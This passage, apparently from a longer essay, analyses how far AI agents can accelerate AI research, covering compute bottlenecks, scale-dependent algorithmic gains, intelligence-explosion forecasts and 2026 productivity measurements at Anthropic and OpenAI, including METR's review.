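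A laboratory can also use the gain to run more experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that 1% more computing for experiments raises a laboratory's total research effort by about 0.67%. Running twice as many experiments would therefore multiply research effort by about 1.59 (2^0.67). By their figures, OpenAI's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025 and its staff 2.3-fold, so its research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, doubling its experiments would put the company about five months ahead of where it would otherwise be.

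### Which parts of AI research a machine can score

Making code faster is only one part of AI research. The table divides the work into six parts, starting with those where a machine can most easily score success.

| Part | What a machine can score | Typical cost of one test |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Same output in less time | Seconds on one chip |
| Serving models to users | Cost and delay on recorded requests | Minutes on a few machines |
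| Small training runs | Time needed to reach a given loss | Minutes on eight chips |
| Post-training, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant | Test scores, which only partly reflect what users want | Hours or days |
| Large-scale pretraining | Loss at full size | Up to months in a data centre |
| Choosing what to work on | Nothing until the research is done | Possibly years |

There is little public evidence on how large each part is, and it mixes computing, staff and results.

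Chips spend most of their computing time running kernels, but any one kernel usually takes up little of that time. For example, the Gemini kernel that AlphaEvolve improved took about 5% of training time.

Serving can use far more chips than training a flagship model does. Meta used 16,000 of its 400,000 GPUs to train Llama 3, according to *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 Interconnects essay by Nathan Lambert, who works on training open language models. Meta used the other 96% for everything else, including its work on advertisements and posts.

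*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. That would make experiments a quarter of the combined spending. The figure doesn't separate small training runs from post-training experiments.

Post-training seems to need an unusual amount of human judgement. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said in a September 2026 podcast that post-training teams are large because people have to decide how a model should behave in countless situations, according to 张's Chinese summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"). Lambert estimates in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 Interconnects essay, that over 90% of the challenge lies in the last 1–3% of performance. An agent can therefore raise a test score quickly and still have most of the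 hard work left.

Choosing what to work on needs almost no computing, but it can matter more than everything else. In the same podcast, Charlie O'Neill of the company Baseten gave the example of GPT. DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train a model to predict the next token in large amounts of text. No score would have led an agent to switch from games to text.

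Faster programs mostly make it cheaper to run AI on the research tasks it can already do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates this effect from improvements in AI's abilities, which reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do. In the strictest case, where every task requires a fixed amount of work, if human-only tasks take up 40% of the effort, research can speed up by at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5×. Cheaper AI can bring a laboratory closer to that limit, which rises only when AI becomes able to do more of the tasks.

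### Gains that appear only at scale

Agents can test new algorithms on small training runs in minutes and get a clear score. That makes small runs look like the best place to search for new algorithms, but Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect smaller gains from this search than the history of algorithmic progress suggests.

Researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, swapped its components for older versions, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the Transformer itself, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual reductions gives 21.7, which is almost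 three times too high.

So most of the 22,000× was missing. The researchers then trained models of several sizes and compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer. To reach a lower loss, which takes a larger training run, it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives:

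| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two gains grow with scale, so 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could account for depended on larger training runs. At the scale of their small experiments, total progress might have been only about 20×, less than the 32× that hardware would gain in ten years if it doubled every two years.

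The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352× comes from a very long extrapolation, and researchers have spent much less effort learning to scale LSTMs than Transformers. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, which better training data might partly explain. But the main finding doesn't depend on the extrapolation, because the gap widened within the range the experiments covered.

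An agent that keeps whatever scores best in a small run can reject designs that would be better at scale. Suppose a new design is 5% less efficient than the old one in a small test, but its relative efficiency improves 1.3-fold with every tenfold increase in computation. With a million times the computation, it would be 0.95 × 1.3⁶, or about 4.6, times as efficient as the old one. A contest like the NanoGPT speedrun would reject it. The agent could instead test each candidate at several sizes and compare the trends, but four sizes, each using ten times as much computation as the last, would take 1,111 times as much computation as the smallest test alone.

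Small searches can still find improvements that help at every scale. Muon, for example, spread from the speedrun to much larger models. But small-scale improvements to existing designs have contributed little compared with changes like the Transformer.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for and found a different kind. Eth and Davidson draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same history. Each increase in computing may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries, which would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.

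*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also gives a simple extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of computing used for training. If A is 100 and T is 50, capability is 50 × 50 = 2,500. Doubling T raises capability to 10,000, but doubling A changes nothing because the laboratory can't yet use the better algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues count arithmetic operations, so their measure leaves out work like FlashAttention, which saves time without reducing the arithmetic. Faster code of this kind has an advantage because its savings usually carry over to large runs on the same chips. The time saved can be used for more training computation. In the example, a 1.25× speedup would raise T from 50 to 62.5 and capability by 56%.

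### When experiments limit research

AI that could do every part of the research would still need chips to test its ideas. How much this slows progress depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, abundant labour can largely make up for scarce computing. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing puts a ceiling on research speed. The standard formula is

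research speed = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is computing and L is labour, both set to 1 today, and a is the weight of computing.

A post from Epoch AI uses a σ of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.4. If computing and labour have equal weight, ten times as much labour makes research 2.4 times as fast, a hundred times as much makes it 3.9 times as fast, and unlimited labour makes it 5.7 times as fast. If computing has a weight of 0.67, which is Ho and Whitfill's estimate of its share of research spending, unlimited labour makes research only 2.7 times as fast.

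Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that manufacturing data are a poor guide to AI research. The data usually cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while automated research could increase labour by many orders of magnitude. They also describe firms hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. Smarter researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failures early. Davidson therefore expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 times today's speed or higher.

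That range rests mainly on Davidson's own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. Data from AI companies would be better evidence.

### Why Whitfill and Wu got two answers

Whitfill and Wu collected such data for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company should buy more computing per employee, and σ measures the strength of that response. Their first model gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace computing. Their second gives −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

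The first model assumes that a laboratory buys computing, and the second assumes that it buys experiments close in size to its largest training run. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by using four times as much of it per researcher. The first model gives a σ of 2, because a twofold price change led to a fourfold change in use. If the largest training run also needs eight times as much computing as before, one experiment at that scale now costs four times as much, and the laboratory can run only half as many per researcher. The second model then gives a σ of 0.5 from the same purchases.

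Data on prices and spending alone can't settle which model is right, because that depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' results support the second model for changes whose benefit grows with scale. Davidson objects that this model fits the past decade poorly. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments near the largest size fell, yet algorithms kept improving.

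The second estimate also has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had only the one report of OpenAI's research spending, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Both estimates rest on 27 observations and some guessed wages, so they do little to settle the question.

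The two models also predict different effects from faster programs. Doubling the speed of all its code lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments of a fixed size. But if the laboratory uses the speedup to double the computation in its largest training run, it can run no more experiments near the new maximum size than it could near the old one.

### Can feedback outrun diminishing returns?

Eth and Davidson argue that automated research could accelerate by itself, even on a fixed set of chips. They begin with an AI system that can do all the work of AI research. Suppose it produces one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, progress keeps accelerating and, in this simple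 model, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes three months, the third takes 4.5, and progress slows down.

The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. (If parallel work causes no losses, r is 1/β in the research equation.) Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson report these central estimates:

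| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems such as SAT | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general, very roughly | 4 |

They then add an allowance for new abilities, which efficiency measures miss, and arrive at 1 to 4 for AI software. They lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed supply of computing, because these fields had growing supplies.

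Their case is strongest against the claim that diminishing returns alone must stop the feedback. Ideas became harder to find in all these fields, yet in most of them efficiency still grew faster than research effort. But every estimate in the table comes from an objective that a machine can score, and the argument depends on returns being about as good in post-training and in choosing what to work on.

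Ho and Whitfill reach a lower figure by counting computing power as part of research effort. Using OpenAI's growth rates, they estimate r at about 0.96. If the supply of chips stops growing, only the third of research effort that comes from labour can still grow, which reduces r to about 0.32. Even their higher estimates, based on counts of published papers, fall below 1 after this correction. They stress that the data are poor. For example, the figures leave out academic research that companies also benefit from.

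Eth and Davidson reply that experiments need less computing when algorithms improve, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them. They add that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing. Their reply is convincing for a design that already works, as OpenAI's did, but weaker for choosing between new designs whose advantages grow at different rates.

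Training time is another obstacle, since a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest spending part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. For instance, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for a better model.

Davidson and Houlden turned this argument into a forecast. They assume that full automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8, and that r has a median of 1.2. In about 60% of their simulations, AI then makes more than three years of progress in under a year, and in about 20% it makes more than ten. They set σ to 1, halfway between easy and poor substitution, so their results depend on the question that Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle.

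The forecast also starts only when AI can replace every researcher at a company, so it doesn't estimate what a laboratory gains from AI that excels at kernels and small training runs but can't choose research directions.

### Lambert's and Erdil's case for gradual progress

Lambert accepts that AI is already improving AI, but expects inefficiencies to keep the process roughly linear. One is that agents can automate only narrow work. They are good at improving a single metric, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. During Lambert's doctorate, researchers had high hopes for AutoML, which automatically searched for better network designs and settings, but it never changed how Lambert worked. In 2025 Lambert wrote that GPU efficiency and lower loss weren't really what limited training.

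A reader who expects rapid acceleration commented on the 2025 essay that the forecasts Lambert criticized don't rely on efficiency alone. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from that year, estimates that automating all coding would make AI research about 5 times as fast. It estimates a speedup of about 25 times only once AI beats people at all of AI research, including messy work with data. The reader thought even 5 was too high and suggested 3. Both sides therefore agree that automating scorable engineering work would bring a limited speedup, but they disagree about how soon AI will master the rest of AI research.

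The reader also suggested that a laboratory could train for the rest by rewarding a model when its research idea improves a small training run, or by having it predict the results of experiments. This would make it possible to score part of research judgement, although rewards based on small runs would again miss ideas that work only at scale.

Lambert also objects that one researcher can get a great deal from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day for a large number of them. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions, as happened in the experiments on NanoGPT and post-training. By Amdahl's law, the best researchers' intuition and the time needed to run experiments then limit how fast the whole process can go. This objection is weaker if AI can choose the tasks itself.

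Lambert also expects companies to ration computing, because serving customers brings in revenue and managers are unlikely to give agents billions of dollars' worth of chips. The reader replied that if agents quickly made AI cheaper to run, the lower serving costs would pay for those chips. This argument applies particularly well to faster code, since a laboratory can measure the savings directly.

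Lambert's 2025 essay took seriously the complaint that AI had made no discoveries. That part of its case is weaker now that AI has refuted the exponential time hypothesis. But a proof checker could score that work, and no comparable tool can check whether an idea in AI research is worth pursuing.

Ege Erdil focuses more on how long full automation will take, and his median date for it is 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that acceleration from software alone would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. A tenfold improvement takes about two years at threefold progress a year, so even this sceptical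 limit allows a substantial jump.

### The AI Futures Project's model

Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast when AI will take over the remaining work. Their model, which AI Futures updated in 2026, starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The milestone is an "Automated Coder", AI so good that a company would rather give up its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

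A simplified version of the model uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2× today, an uplift of 20× at the milestone, and five months for the uplift minus one to double. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If today's uplift were only 1.2×, it would take about 33 months. If today's uplift were 2× but the doubling time were ten months, it would take about 42 months.

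The strength of this approach is that forecasters don't need to know in advance which parts of research AI will find difficult, because any coding tasks that resist automation already reduce today's uplift. But the extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be automated at the same exponential rate, and one of the forecasters notes that the trend could slow if models' reliability or alignment became the bottleneck.

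To forecast the step from an Automated Coder to an automated researcher, the model includes "research taste", roughly the ability to choose good experiments, and assumes that this ability improves as effective compute grows. This step goes from work that a machine can score to work that it can't, and Lambert would expect it to be much slower. The 2026 update also takes into account that a software improvement often helps only after a laboratory has trained a new AI model with it, which somewhat slowed the forecast acceleration.

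New evidence made the forecasters more optimistic about AI's progress in research taste. They report preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. But the tasks had verifiable answers, so the results don't show whether the model could choose a research direction whose value takes years to appear.

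## What has been measured inside AI laboratories

The AI Futures Project's forecast starts from a judgement about how much faster AI already makes software engineers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published internal figures that can replace some of this guesswork. The figures can also be used to test what the history of program optimization suggests, which is that agents bring large gains on work a machine can score but a much smaller gain to research as a whole.

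### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR made the most thorough of these measurements. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and took roughly 2.5 full-time employees. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

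METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Without it, readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

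Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them.

### From benchmark scores to a rate

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of new models rose before and after October 2025. METR could include models that Anthropic never released, because it knew when most Anthropic employees got access to them.

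Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, so Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

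The estimate also depends on which models are included. Adding the newer internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The internal models make a lasting change in that rate more likely.

However, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, so the baseline may be too low. If the earlier rate had been 20% higher, the recent rate would be 1.6× the baseline instead of 1.9×.

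When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4×. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. In the first case, 1.9× would be too high.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the causes, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

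The 80% figure lets us estimate the research speedup, which is the rate of progress with AI divided by the rate without it. If Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old rate, the acceleration is 0.9. If a fifth of that had other causes, Anthropic would have progressed at 1 + 0.18 = 1.18 times its old rate without AI, so AI made progress 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6 times as fast. The same calculation starting from 1.4× gives 1.3×. Both estimates leave out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.

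Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how METR treated bottlenecks such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. This saves people's time even if the experiments run no faster.

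### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's public estimates rose during the year. In April the company wrote that AI's contribution was "well short" of a sustained doubling of the company's progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products and systems.

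In the same report, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, with models scoring so high that the tests could no longer show which model was better.

A private version that METR read was less definite about the factor of two. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that its true speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. With a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2.

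In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its November filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

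Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research that Claude leads, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take people, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

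If that 26% had taken people no time and AI had not helped with the rest, they would have finished their work 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. A twofold speedup would therefore require AI to save a lot of time on the work that people still lead. This fits METR's account, which is mainly about AI helping researchers rather than replacing them.

### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. An agent workday is eight hours of an agent running, including any time it spends repeating a mistake. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day.

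In November, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human intervention. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The kinds of tasks that researchers delegated also changed over those months, and that alone can raise the success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones. If a tenth of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 30.5%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and start delegating equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the rate rises to 52.5% even though the agents haven't improved.

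In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of agents' output, and more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In interviews for the November report, researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Codex's reported contribution is evidence against a fixed boundary that limits agents to scorable engineering and leaves new ideas to people.

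### Why code that serves models scores so low

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing inference code. The history of program optimization would suggest that agents should do well at writing inference code, because a machine can easily measure the cost and delay of serving a model to users.

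Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI measured something different from what an optimization benchmark measures. A search for a faster kernel needs only one success among many attempts, while a researcher who delegates a task wants that attempt to work. If each attempt independently has a 25% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%. So an agent that usually fails at a delegated task can still be useful in an automated search if a reliable test identifies its successes.

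Besides running fast, serving code has to handle requests of very different lengths, share memory among users and keep working when a machine fails. Speed is easy to score, but someone has to write tests for the other requirements. Experts have already worked hard on this code, so the remaining tasks may be unusually difficult.

Grouping tasks by how long they take a person can also hide differences in difficulty. Three hours of watching a training run may be mostly waiting, while three hours of writing serving code may need concentration throughout. OpenAI's success rates are compatible with all of these explanations.

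Success rates from different companies are even harder to compare. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May, up from 26% six months earlier. This doesn't show that Claude was better than OpenAI's agents, because each company chose its own tasks and its own definition of success.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies a large productivity gain.

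Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, and assumes that each took half of researchers' time before AI. In a standard economic model, output then grows with the square root of the amount of code if the other work stays the same:

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Researcher uplift here means how many times faster people would have to do everything, without AI, to achieve as much as they do with it.

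This model assumes a particular answer to how easily code can substitute for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, extra code is worth less, but the result barely changes, as Kwa's calculations show:

| Ease of substitution (σ) | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor) | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 (easy) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

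If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster spend less time coding. They would write eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding 23 times as productive, which would also free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup would produce the same amount of code.

The argument relies on researchers dividing their time sensibly and on a line of code being worth as much as before. Kwa considers several ways in which this could be wrong:

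- AI may speed up low-stakes code more than important code. Allowing for this lowers the uplift to between 2.33× and 2.66×.
- AI may use more lines for the same purpose. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, the eightfold rise becomes 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to roughly 2×.
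- People may write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.
- People may write more code because writing it with AI is fun.

Kwa's reply to the second objection is that code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it. More verbose code therefore can't explain much of the rise from 2.5 to 8 times. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5×.

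Others at METR disagree, and the objections are stronger when combined. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and half of the remaining code has little value, useful code has risen 2.7-fold, and the same formula gives an uplift of only 1.6×. Anthropic's count also includes anyone who merged code in the past year, some of whom presumably work on products instead of research.

Research as a whole speeds up less than researchers do, because it also needs chips for experiments. Kwa uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that research speed is proportional to researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.5× would then make research 1.66 times as fast, and doubling research speed would take an uplift of about 3.5×.

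### How fast people think they are

Researchers' own estimates are easier to collect than benchmark scores, and much less reliable. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, though it is weak evidence about current models, which are far better, or about people who have since learned to use them.

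METR can't easily repeat the trial, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Instead, it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The median respondent said that AI had made them 3 times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR (2026) expected speed to overstate value. For example, someone who produces three times as many charts in a day may need only a few of them.

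Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial. Their estimate is close to what the developers in the trial had wrongly believed. The two groups did different work, so the estimate may still be right, but the survey cannot confirm it.

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures: in March 2026, their median estimate was that AI had increased their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to have been as useful as having everyone work at four times their normal speed. By Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold uplift would have made research 2.1 times as fast, but the company said at the time that research was well short of twice as fast.

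By October, the average answer in informal polls on Slack, where staff voted with emoji, was that Anthropic's best internal model made them 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks that such a figure could be roughly right. The argument has three steps:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. To double progress overall, algorithms have to improve about 2–3 times as fast.
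2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4–9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift needed to keep going at the new rate rises to perhaps 10 times.

This shows that a 12-fold uplift and a twofold acceleration are compatible, but the poll can't independently support the acceleration unless people can judge their own speed. METR had already criticized Anthropic's use of surveys in a review of the company's February risk report. METR (2026) found that the survey results provided little information about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

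Asking people what they would give up for AI may work better. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would trade for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this answer implies that 60% of the team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, so agents multiply output per person by 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67. The choice was hypothetical, but the implied multiplier is much closer to METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration than to the emoji votes.

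### Could faster code explain the acceleration?

None of these figures isolates the effect of faster programs.

| Figure | What it measures | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays | Activity | Wasted effort, falling prices |
| Lines of merged code | Activity | Wordy or barely useful code |
| Experiments per researcher | Activity | More chips, less work to set up each experiment |
| Success on delegated tasks | Capability of agents | Which tasks people delegate |
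| Growth of AECI | Capability of new models | Algorithms, data, hiring and chips |
| Surveys and polls | Opinion | Wording, enthusiasm |

Lines of code are an especially poor guide, because an engineer can make a program faster by deleting code. A direct test would compare how long the same model takes to train on the same chips with a laboratory's code from October 2025 and with its code from October 2026.

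Without such a test, the hardware limit still gives a rough bound. Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, as Davidson and Houlden estimate, and AECI rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase. A rate of 1.9× then means an extra 0.9 years of progress in one year, equivalent to 10^0.9, or about 8, times as much effective compute. If Anthropic's programs ran at 40% of the hardware limit in October 2025, perfect code would have made them 2.5 times as fast, adding 0.4 years of progress, less than half of the extra 0.9. Raising them to 70% of the limit, a more realistic goal, would add 0.24 years, or about a quarter of the extra progress.

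With the lower estimate of 1.4×, the extra progress is 0.4 years. Perfect code could account for all of it, and the more realistic improvement for about 60%. The bound is loose because the 40% is an assumption, lower-precision arithmetic can raise the limit, and a laboratory could use the time it saves to run experiments that lead to larger discoveries.

The next year of data should be more informative. Programs that have gone from 40% to 70% of the hardware limit can speed up by at most another 1.43× on the same chips, equivalent to less than two months of progress. If Anthropic's models keep improving at 1.9 times the old rate through October 2027, faster code can't be the main reason.
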